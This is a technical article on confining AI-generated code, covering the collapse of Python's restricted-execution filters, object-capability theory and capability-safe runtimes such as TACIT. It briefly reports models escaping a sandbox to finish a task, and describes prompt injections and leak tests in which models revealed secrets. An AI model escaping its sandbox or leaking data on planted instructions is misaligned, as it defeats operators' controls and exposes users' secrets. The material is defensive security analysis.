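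Hugging Face no longer presents the local executor as suitable for untrusted code. Its *Python code executors* reference for version 1.26.0 describes the executor as "not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote one. The local executor still restricts imports and built-in functions and has a time limit. It also keeps its state between programs, as LocalREPL does. This is convenient for the model, but it weakens any check that examines only one program at a time, because a harmful action can be split across several programs that each look harmless.

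### What the language maintainers decided

Python's maintainers once offered restricted execution themselves. The `rexec` module ran code with access only to modules and functions that its developers considered safe, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that code could use only some of its attributes. *Restricted Execution*, a chapter of the old Python library manual, compares this approach to a padded cell, where untrusted code is supposed to stay inside and deal with the system only through interfaces that trusted code defines. DrugClaw similarly combines restricted names with a proxy.

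In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), announced that he would disable both modules because they had serious security problems that the project lacked the resources to fix. He told anyone using them to protect a system from anonymously submitted code to stop immediately. The manual later warned of "not readily fixable security holes", and Python 3 removed the *rexec* module, according to Python's page on it.

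Van Rossum wrote in the log message for the code change, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47* (gvanrossum, 2003), that `rexec` had not been safe since new-style classes arrived in Python 2.2. These brought built-in types and programmers' own classes into one system, which made the language more consistent but also gave programs new ways to get from one object to another. This broke the filter even though nobody had made a mistake in the filter itself. Van Rossum also mentioned known problems in older versions, but he considered the new holes much bigger.

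Dower proposed audit hooks mainly for logging and made clear from the start that they were not another attempt at a sandbox. He argued that detecting an intrusion matters more than blocking it early, because blocked attackers tend to switch to methods that are harder to detect. Some people tried to build sandboxes with the hooks anyway. In March 2021, a security competition used audit hooks for one of its challenges, and Python's security team received several reports as a result. Victor Stinner, a CPython developer who posts as vstinner (2021), replied on the bug tracker that the hooks work as a deny list and so by design cannot be complete, since any operation without an event is a possible way out. He thought this was perfectly fine for a logging feature and asked for clearer documentation, which the 2022 warning provided.

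Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a module named `vm` that runs code in a separate context with its own global variables. The code stays in the same process, although the module's name suggests a virtual machine. The Node.js documentation states that the module is not a security mechanism and that developers should not use it to run untrusted code.

Java had the most ambitious design, the Security Manager, which dates from its first release. Java's own libraries called it to authorize sensitive operations such as opening a file or a connection. Later versions could give different permissions to different pieces of code in one process. The developers of OpenJDK, the main implementation of Java, deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 with a proposal called JEP 411, and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025, with JEP 486. They said that server applications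 rarely used it, that it had not been the main protection for code on users' machines for many years, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. For code that needs a sandbox, they pointed to mechanisms outside the Java process, such as containers.

The Java decision is weaker evidence than the Python one that in-process restrictions cannot work, because it was made mainly because the restrictions were little used and hard to maintain. But Java's developers controlled the language and its standard library, built the checks in from the beginning and maintained them for more than 25 years. A small agent runtime team that adds a filter to Python from outside lacks these advantages and is unlikely to do better.

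### What in-process filters are good for

Filters inside the interpreter start quickly, need no extra infrastructure, and work against programs not designed to defeat them. Saveliev and colleagues defend them for these reasons. They recognise that a malicious input file could cause code to run, because their prompts include rows of the user's data. They claim only that their checks make "accidental or casual misuse difficult", and say that stopping a patient adversary would require isolating the process, which they have not attempted.

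This is a reasonable choice for the functions that SeqMaestro generates. Each function computes a property of a sequence, so it doesn't need files or the network, and a strict filter rarely interferes with it. SeqMaestro discards and counts any function that fails a check, so if a prompt begins to produce unusable code, the drop in candidates is visible. However, the filter covers only these functions. For their published results, Saveliev and colleagues used an agent that had access to a shell and the filesystem and could write other code as it worked. An attacker who steered that agent would have little reason to try to get past the filter.

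DrugClaw's figures suggest that a strict filter can interfere little with ordinary work. Its checks rejected fewer than 1% of generated programs, and its time limit stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls. In either case, the runtime sends the original query to the database tool's own search function, so the user may still get an answer. The programs came from ordinary use, so the figures do not show how well the filter stops hostile ones.

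For the report reader, limiting the built-ins to a short list would stop a faulty program from deleting the wrong file by ordinary means, and an audit hook could log every file that the process opens. Both are worth having, as long as the developers do not treat them as a reason to leave the key and the database password where generated code can reach them.

It is harder to predict how well filters work against an overeager model, which can respond to a filter's error message by writing another program. A weak model would probably give up or choose a permitted method, but a stronger one is likely to know Python's object model well, and Anthropic has already reported models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A filter that was adequate for an older model's accidents may therefore become inadequate when the developers upgrade the model.

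## How does a capability differ from a rule?

The filters described so far start with a program that can reach almost everything in its process, and try to block the dangerous parts. In a capability design, the program starts with access to nothing, and the runtime gives it references to the objects its task needs. Each reference is a capability, which identifies a resource, carries the right to use it, and cannot be forged by the program.

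With capabilities, the developers of the report reader would give generated code an object named `reports`, which can read the files in `/srv/reports` and do nothing else. They would not need a rule about the key file, because the code would have no way to reach it. This works only in a language where code can reach files solely through the objects it is given. Python does not enforce this, so the Python-like examples in this section are pseudocode.

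### Names and references

According to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many users' programs at once. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation, and a program picks one by its position in the list. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, compares this list to the table of open files that Unix keeps for each process. A Unix program refers to an open file by a small number, its file descriptor. The program can use any number, but the number works only if the kernel has an open file at that position in the process's table.

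Miller uses two Unix commands to show why this matters. Both copy a file:

```
cp q1.txt copy.txt
cat < q1.txt > copy.txt
```

The shell gives `cp` two file names as strings, and `cp` opens the files itself. Since a user might type any name, `cp` needs the right to open any of the user's files. When `cat` copies a file through redirection, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` their descriptors, so `cat` needs no other access to the filesystem. Ordinary Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's rights.

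A program that calls `open()` with a string relies on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The caller presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account runs the process. The one-line program in the report reader could print the API key by supplying only a name, because its process already had permission to read the key.

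The word "capability" also has looser uses, in which it doesn't mean a reference to a particular resource. POSIX capabilities are a fixed set of flags for a process, each of which grants a power such as changing the owner of any file. Some papers about agents use the word for a table of permissions that the runtime checks at each tool call.

### How a program gets a reference

In Miller's model, a running system consists of objects that hold references to one another and send messages, such as method calls, along those references. An object can act only on references that it already holds or that arrive in a message. It can come to hold a reference in four ways:

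- Initial conditions: the object already has the reference when the analysis begins. The report reader's runtime starts out with an object for the directory `/srv/reports`.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another gets the first reference to it. A generated program that creates a list of matching reports is at first the only holder of that list.
- Endowment: the creator gives a new object some references that the creator already has. The runtime creates the generated program with a reference to `reports`.
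- Introduction: an object that has references to two others sends one of them to the other. If the program calls `count_words(reports)`, the function it calls can now use `reports` too.

An object can get a reference to another object in only four ways, which Miller sums up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references of any length joins two groups of objects, regardless of which way each reference points, no sequence of calls can ever connect them.

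Under a rule, `open("/srv/secrets/api.key")` is a well-formed request that some mechanism has to reject, and that mechanism has to get every such decision right. In a capability system, a request is a message to a particular object, so a program without a reference to that object cannot make the request. The program can still contain the text `/srv/secrets/api.key`, but knowing a file's name gives no access to the file unless the program also holds an object that can look it up.

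A capability system withholds a function by ensuring that no chain of references leads from the program to it. Removing `open` from Python's table of built-ins doesn't do this, because the program can still reach the function through other objects.

The design still uses some file names. When generated code calls `reports.read("q1.txt")`, the `reports` object has to interpret the string within its own directory, and its developers must make sure that a path such as `../secrets/api.key` does not lead outside it. They could avoid the problem with a method that returns one object for each report, so that the program chooses among objects and never supplies a file name.

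### What the report reader's code can reach

Because all access follows references, a developer can draw the system as a graph and work out what a program might reach. Suppose that `directory` can read, change and delete files in `/srv/reports`, that `reports` is a read-only view of it, and that `out` collects printed text:

```
runtime    ->  directory, reports, out, model client, key file, database
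program    ->  reports, out
reports    ->  directory
directory  ->  q1.txt, q2.txt, q3.txt, q4.txt
```

The calculation starts with the program and repeatedly adds whatever the objects found so far refer to. The first step adds `reports` and `out`, the second adds `directory`, and the third adds the four report files, after which there is nothing new to add. The runtime has references to the key file and the database, but none of the objects found refers to the runtime, so the program can't reach either one unless the runtime passes it on.

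For the original report reader, the same calculation starts with `open` and Python's import function and ends with the full process authority.

Miller separates permission from authority. A program has permission to use an object if it holds a direct reference to that object. Its authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through other objects. The generated program has permission to use only `reports` and `out`, but it has authority to read the four reports because it can use `reports` to fetch their text.

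Whether the program can also change the reports depends on how `reports` behaves. The graph alone does not rule this out, since `reports` holds a reference to `directory` and might hand it over. A developer who reads the code of `reports` can see that its only method returns text. Miller describes these as two upper bounds on what a program will eventually be able to do:

actual authority ⊆ bound from the graph and known behaviour ⊆ bound from the graph alone

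In general, nobody can calculate the actual authority, because it depends on what every program will do. The bound from the graph alone is easy to calculate but often too pessimistic. The middle bound is safe and more useful, provided the developer understands the few objects whose behaviour it takes into account. Generated code should never be one of those objects, because nobody has read it.

| Effect | With `open` and imports | With `reports`, from the graph alone | With `reports`, given its code |
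|---|---|---|---|
| Read the four reports | yes | yes | yes |
| Change or delete reports | yes, if the account may | yes | no |
| Read the key file | yes | no | no |
| Use the database password | yes | no | no |
| Send text to the model provider | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, the program has no reference to the network, but the runtime sends whatever the program prints to the model provider. The program therefore has authority to send the reports' contents there, although it has no permission to open a connection. This is probably acceptable for a service meant to have a model read the reports, but a developer who checked only direct references would miss this authority.

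### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party leads to misuse its own authority. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, took the term from a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. It had a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and the failure went as follows:

1. The company wanted usage statistics, so it had the compiler write them to a file, `(SYSX)STAT`. To make this possible, it gave the compiler the right to write files in SYSX.
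2. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

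Each component worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and when it tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using.

Access lists, which record for each file who may use it, do not solve this. The company could leave the compiler off the list for `BILL`, but the list for `STAT` has to include it, so a user could name `STAT` and destroy the statistics instead. Having the compiler check the output file's name does not work well either. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some could legitimately write to SYSX, and the compiler's developers could not list every sensitive file someone might add later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained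 fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a file object instead of a name:

```
# names and access lists
compile(source, debug_name):
    open("(SYSX)STAT").append(statistics)
    open(debug_name).write(debug_output)

# capabilities
compile(source, debug_file):
    stat_file.append(statistics)
    debug_file.write(debug_output)
```

The company gives the compiler `stat_file` at installation, and the user supplies `debug_file` with each request. A user who has no capability for `BILL` cannot pass one to the compiler. The user also cannot redirect debugging output to `STAT` through the compiler's own reference, because the compiler uses that reference only for statistics. Neither line of the second version needs to check a name. A set of lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describes the same arrangement using Unix file descriptors, where a separate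 launcher opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

The report reader's `read_report` function is also a deputy, because it takes a file name from code that should have little authority and opens the file with the runtime's authority. Its check for paths keeps it from becoming a confused deputy, but the developers would need a similar check in every other function that accepts a file name.

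*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves, for a small formal language, that capabilities do not prevent all confused deputy attacks. They stop an attacker from explicitly naming a resource it has no right to use, but the attacker may still influence which of its own capabilities a deputy uses, or what it does with them. For example, if a user wants a summary by email, the runtime might give the program an object that can send messages. A planted sentence in a report could then lead the model to write a program that sends the wrong text or uses the wrong address. The program holds every reference legitimately, so the capability system has nothing to block. An object that can send only to the user's own address would limit the harm.

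Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent every attack of this kind, but considered those restrictions too strict for almost any practical program. They proposed a less restrictive solution that tracks where each value came from.

### Weaker and revocable references

A reference gives its holder complete and permanent access to an object. To give less, a developer creates another object that holds the original reference and passes on only some requests. This is attenuation, and it takes ordinary code:

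```python
def make_read_only(directory):
    def read(name):
        return directory.read(name)
    return Object(read=read)
```

The returned object has a `read` method but none for writing or deleting. The developers could also make it refuse certain files, log each request or stop after a hundred reads.

Revocation uses a similar object that forwards messages until someone switches it off. Miller credits the design to Redell, who described it in 1974:

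```python
def make_revocable(target):
    enabled = True
    def forward(method, *args):
        if not enabled:
            raise Error("access revoked")
        return target.call(method, *args)
    def revoke():
        enabled = False
    return Forwarder(forward), revoke

reports, revoke = make_revocable(make_read_only(directory))
run(generated_code, {"reports": reports, "out": out})
revoke()
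```

Every method call on the forwarder goes through `forward`. The runtime gives the forwarder to the generated program and keeps `revoke` for itself. When the task ends, the runtime calls `revoke`, and the forwarder stops working for the program and anything the program passed it to. This is useful in a runtime that keeps variables between programs, because a later program cannot use a reference that an earlier one saved.

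The forwarder is reliable only if the target never gives out direct references. If `directory` had a method that returned file objects, a program could get one through the forwarder and keep using it after revocation. A membrane solves this by wrapping every object that passes through it, in either direction, in its own forwarder. One call revokes all of these forwarders. The membrane leaves plain data unwrapped because revocation can't take back text that a program has already read.

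A developer can write these objects without changing the operating system or the language, so it is practical to create a new restriction for a single task, such as access to only two of the four reports for ten minutes. A mistake in one of these objects affects only those who rely on it, not every program on the machine, as a mistake in a kernel's access rules would.

### What the language must guarantee

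The whole argument assumes that references are the only way to reach anything. Most programming languages leave other ways open, usually for convenience. Miller points out that ordinary programs depend on what the language lets them do, while a secure program also depends on what the language prevents its adversaries from doing. The language has to provide four guarantees:

- Memory safety. Code cannot read or write memory outside the objects it may use. C++ fails here because a program can turn any integer into a pointer.
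- Unforgeable references. A program cannot build a reference from a name or a number, and no general function, such as a debugging tool that lists every object in memory, hands them out.
- Encapsulation. Code that holds `reports` can call its methods but cannot look inside it and take `directory`.
- No powerful globals. Names that all code can use give no access to files, the network or shared data that programs can change.

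Miller judged that Java came close. Its references are unforgeable, but code could communicate through class variables, and whoever loaded the code could not withhold the names of some system classes that gave access to the outside world. Python is further away. Its global `open` function gives code access to files, and its reflection features let code bypass encapsulation, so `make_read_only` would enforce nothing in an ordinary Python process.

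The function that starts new code should also give the program only the references that the caller passes in, a property Miller calls loader isolation. Python's `exec()` accepts a program and a set of references but does not provide this isolation.

A runtime that gets these guarantees from a language depends on the language's implementation and on the code of every object it passes to the generated program. Its trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, includes both of these but not the generated program.

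### Three classic objections

Researchers had rejected capabilities for decades on three grounds, which Miller and colleagues answered in a 2003 paper. USENIX Security, a leading conference, turned the paper down, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*.

A table can show access permissions with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is a column of this table and a list of capabilities is a row. The two seem to hold the same information, so many people believed that capabilities are access lists in another form.

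Miller and colleagues accept that the table can describe both at a given moment, but reply that it leaves out how rights change and how programs name resources. With access lists, a program names a file with a string and the system looks up the right separately. This separation made the compiler a confused deputy. In practice, access lists also refer to user accounts, which change rarely, while a capability system can give different rights to each running program or object. This difference is decisive here because the runtime's own code and the generated code run under one account, and an access list for that account cannot give them different rights.

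Rajani and colleagues later formally proved that capabilities and access control differ. They defined one small language with two sets of rules for running it. Under access control, the system checks each write. Under capabilities, code may not even hold a reference for writing to a location it has no right to change. Every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under access control, but not the other way round. For example, a program that may write to one location but not another can still store a reference to the forbidden location under access control, while the capability rules stop it. Both sets of rules prevented unauthorised writes, so the difference is in what code may hold.

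In the object-capability model, a program can pass a reference only to an object that it can already reach, so a developer can confine a program by giving it no reference to the outside. The objection that capabilities cannot be confined, because anyone who holds one can pass it to anyone else, therefore applies to physical keys but not to this model. The runtime is well placed to confine generated programs because it creates each one and chooses all of its initial references. It could not be as sure about a program that was already running elsewhere and might have other connections.

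Boebert published an influential argument for this objection in 1984. A program with low clearance has a capability to write to a low-security memory area, and it stores that capability in the area itself. A program with high clearance, which may read the area, takes the capability and uses it to write secrets where the first program can read them. Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the program with high clearance can read the data in the area but cannot take a capability from it.

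The objection therefore still holds for capabilities that are just secret strings, such as access tokens for web services. Anyone who learns the string can use it, and generated code could leak it by printing it. The report reader's `out` accepts only text, so a program cannot send `reports` through it, although it can print what the reports contain. The reply also covers only intended channels of communication. Miller excludes covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of operations, from his analysis.

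After `revoke()`, the forwarder no longer does anything, though the program still holds its reference to it. The remaining objection, that nobody can revoke a capability, is therefore correct only in the literal sense. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" of impossibility covered only the arrangement of references and left out what the objects do with the messages they receive.

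Jerry Leichter, a participant in a cryptography mailing list, called *Capability Myths Demolished* a polemic that "cheats a bit" by answering complaints with extensions to the capability model. This criticism does not quite apply to the forwarder, which is an ordinary object and needs no change to the model. But someone has to write the forwarder and use it from the start, because a developer who passes `directory` itself cannot revoke it later. An administrator, by contrast, can edit an access list at any time.

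### The costs that remain

Without powerful globals, a function can use a resource only if other code passes it a reference. Suppose the runtime calls `answer`, which calls `search`, which calls `find_overdue`, and only the last of these reads reports. Each function in the chain still needs `reports` as a parameter, or must belong to an object that received it earlier. If the developers later want `find_overdue` to write to a log, they may have to change all three functions. Passing references this way makes access visible in the code, but it is tedious, and developers may be tempted to put every reference into one "context" object and pass that everywhere, which would give every function access to everything again.

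In a capability system, it is also hard to find out who can use a given resource, because the references are scattered among the objects that hold them. With an access list, an administrator can see which accounts may open the key file by reading its list. Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone permitted to use a resource, but Miller notes that this list would miss anyone whose access goes through a forwarder. Such a list is less informative when developers restrict access more carefully. Access lists have a milder form of this problem, because a Unix process can also pass data from a file to programs that are not on the file's list.

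For a runtime, the more urgent question is usually what a particular generated program can reach, and capabilities make that easier to answer. The developers can follow the graph of references, starting from the ones the runtime passes to the program, as with `reports` and `out`.

Developers still have to pass the right references. If a developer accidentally gives the program `directory` instead of `reports`, nothing raises an error, because holding a reference makes the access legitimate. Rajani and colleagues point out that bugs can leak capabilities this way without breaking any formal rule. With a separate written policy, the system can check access against that policy. Firefox does this at the boundary between websites, where a membrane checks each object that crosses against the browser's policies. In the formal version that Rajani and colleagues studied, the system checks every value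 that a program computes, which they say takes a lot of computation.

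## Can generated code run in a capability-safe language?

An ordinary Python process cannot enforce capabilities, so a runtime that uses them has to run generated code in another language or environment. One way is to start each program with no access to the outside world and add only the objects or functions that the developers choose. A newer way is for a compiler to track capabilities in the program's types and reject the program before it runs if it could misuse one. Both approaches rule out many of the libraries the model would normally use.

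### Starting each program with nothing

JavaScript is a better starting point than Python because the language standard has no functions for files or networks. A program gets these from its host, such as a browser or Node.js, through global objects and modules. JavaScript functions also keep their variables private. Code that holds a function can call it but cannot use it to reach the variables of the module that defined it, whereas in Python it can.

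Hardened JavaScript, which Miller helped to design, is a capability-safe form of the language. Its `lockdown` function freezes the built-in objects that all code in a process shares, such as the one that supplies every array's methods. Without this, one program could replace a common method and affect everything else in the process. The runtime then creates a compartment, which has its own global variables, and runs the generated code inside it. A JavaScript version of the report reader could look like this:

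```js
lockdown();

const lines = [];
const reports = harden({ read: (name) => readReport(String(name)) });
const print = harden((text) => { lines.push(String(text)); });

const program = new Compartment({ reports, print });
program.evaluate(generatedCode);
```

`harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties, so generated code cannot replace `reports.read` with another function. The code can use `reports`, `print` and the harmless parts of the language, and no chain of references leads from these to Node.js's file functions.

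A compartment still shares a process and a thread with the runtime. An endless loop in the compartment stalls the runtime too, and a flaw in the JavaScript engine could expose the runtime's memory. The developers also have to trust the code that implements `lockdown`, any code that ran before it, and every object they pass into the compartment. Generated code can't use libraries that depend on Node.js's own modules, or some older libraries that add features by modifying the built-in objects.

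WebAssembly, a binary format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust, isolates each module as a whole. A module has its own block of memory and can call an outside function only if it lists the function as an import and the host supplies it, so by default it cannot do any input or output. The host can add access through WASI, a standard set of system functions, for example by opening `/srv/reports` in advance and passing the module a handle to that directory. In a comparison of ways to restrict agents, VirtusLab, a software company that promotes Scala, considers leaving a function out stronger than a check, because the function then does not exist for the module. Some WebAssembly runtimes, such as Wasmtime, can also limit how many instructions a module executes, which stops an endless loop.

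This boundary does not depend on the language inside the module. If the developers compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, generated code can use all of Python's reflection, but every object it finds is inside the module. `open` still exists, but works only on files in directories that the host has passed in. The developers have to trust the WebAssembly engine and the functions they supply as imports. Many popular Python packages contain compiled C code, so someone has to build each one for WebAssembly. Packages that start child processes may not work at all.

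V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, can run many isolates, each with its own memory and global variables. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, offers isolates for running generated code under the name Dynamic Workers. *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code* (Agrawal, 2026) describes using them for an agent that writes small programs, such as one that fetches the top stories from Hacker News. The main application creates an isolate and passes it bindings, which are objects whose method calls go back to the application. In the example, the bindings are a logger and a database object with a single method, `query`, that reaches only the current user's data. The application can also block all outgoing connections from the isolate or send them through a service that checks each address.

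Agrawal uses the term "capability-based security" for any design that lists permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, including camera permissions on a phone. A binding is closer to Miller's meaning because the program receives an object and cannot get other objects by naming them.

Agrawal works for Cloudflare, so his account is not independent, but he is clear about what isolates cannot do. They have no filesystem or child processes, keep no state between calls, and run only JavaScript, TypeScript, Python and WebAssembly. The code for his second application, which generates videos, has to clone a repository, install packages and run a web server, so he used a container instead. Developers also have to trust V8, a large engine in which researchers regularly find security flaws. They have to trust their own bindings too, because a `query` method that accepted any database command would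 give generated code access to the whole database, however well the isolate worked.

Hardened JavaScript, WebAssembly and isolates limit which resources a program can reach, but not what it does with text it is allowed to read. As in the earlier capability design, a program with both `reports` and `print` can send a whole report to the model provider. The developers could remove `print`, but then the user would not get an answer.

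### Tracking capabilities in types

A compiler or checker can also enforce capability rules before a program runs. An early example is Joe-E, a subset of Java that Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close presented in 2010. Its checker rejects class variables that hold mutable data, and it hides the parts of Java's library that can reach files or the network without a reference. Miller had identified both as shortcomings of Java. A program that passes the checker still runs on a standard Java system.

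TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) goes further by recording in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it on Scala 3 and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. In their view, older capability languages such as Joe-E cannot express the useful requirement that a particular piece of code have no side effects.

The agent runtime itself can stay in Python. It connects to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools to a model, and each program goes through these steps:

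1. The model writes a Scala program and sends it as the argument of a tool call.
2. The Scala compiler checks the program under a set of restrictions called safe mode. If the program fails, the model gets the compiler's error message and can try again.
3. A Scala REPL runs the program, which can reach files, networks and other programs only through TACIT's library.
4. TACIT returns the output to the model.

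Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the library, the system that runs the compiled code and, optionally, a local model for sensitive data. They do not trust the model that writes the code, and they assume it may cooperate fully with an attacker.

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary object that the compiler tracks. A type can have a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type might use. If `f` is a file, the compiler gives these two functions different types:

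```scala
(s: String) => f.write(s)       // String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase    // String -> String
```

The function that writes to the file takes a string, returns no useful value (`Unit`), and may use `f`. The function that converts text to uppercase has an empty capture set, so it is pure. It can compute a result from its argument, but it cannot write a file, open a connection or print.

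A capture set is an upper bound, so a value may use fewer capabilities than its type lists but never more. For functions that take a string and return `Unit`, this gives an order:

```
String -> Unit  <:  String ->{f} Unit  <:  String ->{f, g} Unit  <:  String => Unit
```

`A <: B` means that an `A` can be used wherever a `B` is required, and a double arrow in a function's type lets the function use any capabilities. The compiler therefore accepts a pure function wherever a double-arrow function is required, but rejects a function that may use `f` where a pure one is required. These types set upper bounds similar to those Miller computes from a graph of references, except that the compiler computes a bound for every value before the program starts.

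Tracking also makes capabilities less tedious to use. Scala can fill in some parameters automatically, so a programmer does not have to write `reports` in every call along a chain of functions. Capability languages normally forbid powerful globals, but Scala can allow a global console, because any function that uses the console has it in its capture set.

### File access that ends with a block

Generated code gets access to files by calling this function:

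```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (op: FileSystem^ => T)(using IOCapability): T
```

The caller supplies a directory, `root`, and a block of code, `op`. The function creates a `FileSystem` capability for that directory, runs the block with it, and returns the block's result, of type `T`. The `^` means the compiler tracks the capability.

`T` must be valid outside the block, where the capability no longer exists, so it cannot refer to the capability. If the program returns an open file, or a function that would read one later, the result's capture set includes the capability and the compiler rejects the program. Miller's forwarder does something similar at run time, but only if someone calls `revoke`.

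The types do not control which directory a program may request. Generated code supplies `root` as a string, and TACIT's library checks at run time that each path is inside `root`. This is closer to ambient authority than to Miller's model, since a program could request `/srv/secrets` by name. A later version of the project's README, on Glama's *TACIT* page, describes an outer limit that the operator can set. If the operator does not set one, programs can use only the server's working directory.

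Network access has a weaker default. The program declares the hosts it will use, and the operator can restrict them with a separate list. If the operator sets no list, the generated code can reach any host it declares. This matters even for protected data, because the same README describes functions that can send it to a permitted host. An operator who wants to keep the reports private should therefore set the list.

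Odersky and colleagues also describe a stricter arrangement, in which developers prepare an environment for each request, containing, for example, one document database and one output file. The report reader's environment would contain an object for `/srv/reports` and no function for requesting anything else.

### Text that code can use but not reveal

TACIT can wrap sensitive data in an object of type `Classified`. Generated code works with the data mainly through one method:

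```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The single arrow in `T -> U` means that the function has to be pure. Suppose the operator of the report reader has marked `/srv/reports` as classified. The compiler would accept this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv/reports") {
  for q <- List("q1", "q2", "q3", "q4") do
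    val report = readClassified("/srv/reports/" + q + ".txt")
    println(report.map(text => q + ": " + text.contains("overdue")))
}
```

The function inside `map` only searches text and builds a string, so it is pure. TACIT sends the printed output to the model as four copies of `Classified(****)`, and to the user, through a separate channel, as lines such as `q1: true`.

The compiler would reject this program:

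```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv/reports") {
  val report = readClassified("/srv/reports/q1.txt")
  report.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text
  }
}
```

Here the function that receives the plain text calls `println`. Printing requires an output capability, so the function's capture set is not empty and its type does not match `String -> String`. The compiler reports the mismatch and the program never runs. Odersky and colleagues found that models in their tests wrote programs much like this one, and others that tried to write classified text to an ordinary file.

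`Classified` stops generated code from printing the reports to the model provider but still lets the user get an answer. Odersky and colleagues argue that a sandbox alone cannot do this. If the sandbox lets a program read a private file and contact a model, the program can leak the file to the model using only permitted operations.

Some tasks, such as summarizing, need a model to read the text. For these, TACIT offers a `chat` function that sends classified text to a trusted model, which can run on the operator's own machine, and wraps the reply. The trusted model has no tools, so an instruction planted in a report could distort the summary but could not make the model send an email. The wrapped reply persists from one program to the next. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write code to compute the length and show it to the user without seeing the summary or the number.

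An agent that cannot see its results also has trouble noticing mistakes. If the reports use the phrase "late payments", the accepted program prints `false` four times, and the model cannot tell that it searched for the wrong word. VirtusLab similarly argues that classifying too much removes most of an agent's usefulness.

### What safe mode forbids

Full Scala has features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler, such as converting a value to a type that does not mention it. According to Scala's *Safe Mode* page, the mode imposes six restrictions:

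- no unchecked type casts or pattern matches;
- no features from `caps.unsafe`, a module of deliberate exceptions to capture checking;
- no `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off compiler checks;
- no run-time reflection;
- capture checking for the whole program, including changes to stored data;
- no global objects unless their own code is safe.

The ban on reflection removes the feature that undermined the Python filters. Safe mode also blocks the standard print functions, and TACIT replaces them with versions that require a capability.

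Useful libraries sometimes need the forbidden features. A developer can mark such a library with `@assumeSafe`, and generated code may then call it. The compiler does not check the claim, so the developer has to establish by other means that the library is safe. In the *Safe Mode* page's email example, generated code cannot call the ordinary mail library, but it can call a small wrapper that shows each message to the user and sends it only if the user agrees. Generated code cannot use the annotation, because it could then declare its own code safe.

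Exceptions are an acknowledged gap in what the types track. Almost any operation can fail, for example by dividing by zero, and Scala's developers considered tracking every possible failure in types impractical. A program could therefore use an exception to carry information out of a pure function. To prevent this, TACIT catches exceptions at run time and hides their details when classified data is involved. This makes debugging harder, because the model may see no error and the user may see an empty answer.

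lampepfl's *TACIT*, the README that Odersky's group published with the code, describes a weaker mechanism than the paper. In March 2026, a validator that searched programs for forbidden patterns enforced the safe subset, and the group planned to move to the compiler's own safe mode. Developers who wrapped a new Java library had to add patterns to stop generated code from calling the library directly. Such a list has the same weakness as the in-process filters for Python, since it covers only what someone thought to include. The later README is inconsistent. It lists the compiler's safe mode as on by default in one place and as an optional addition to the validator in another. An operator should turn it on explicitly.

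### What the experiments found

Odersky and colleagues built their main security test around a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, some of which contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. They added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. TACIT wrapped the secrets in `Classified` in one mode and returned them as plain text in the other, with 131 trials for each model in each mode.

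| Model | Secrets | No leak with injections (120) | No leak with malicious requests (11) | No leak overall (131) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | classified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | classified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

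Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. With it, neither model leaked anything, although MiniMax had been willing to reveal secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks. This is good evidence that the protection does not depend on the model refusing.

Odersky and colleagues designed the test for the exact property that `Classified` is meant to guarantee. If the compiler and the library work, no program can leak a secret through the output that the test inspects. The 100% figures are therefore mainly a check that the implementation works, and they provide little evidence of resistance to attacks on the compiler or TACIT's library. In *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, an abstract for a talk scheduled for 13 October, Biały and Warchoł (2026) mention that people have used frontier AI to search for exploits against TACIT, but they give no results.

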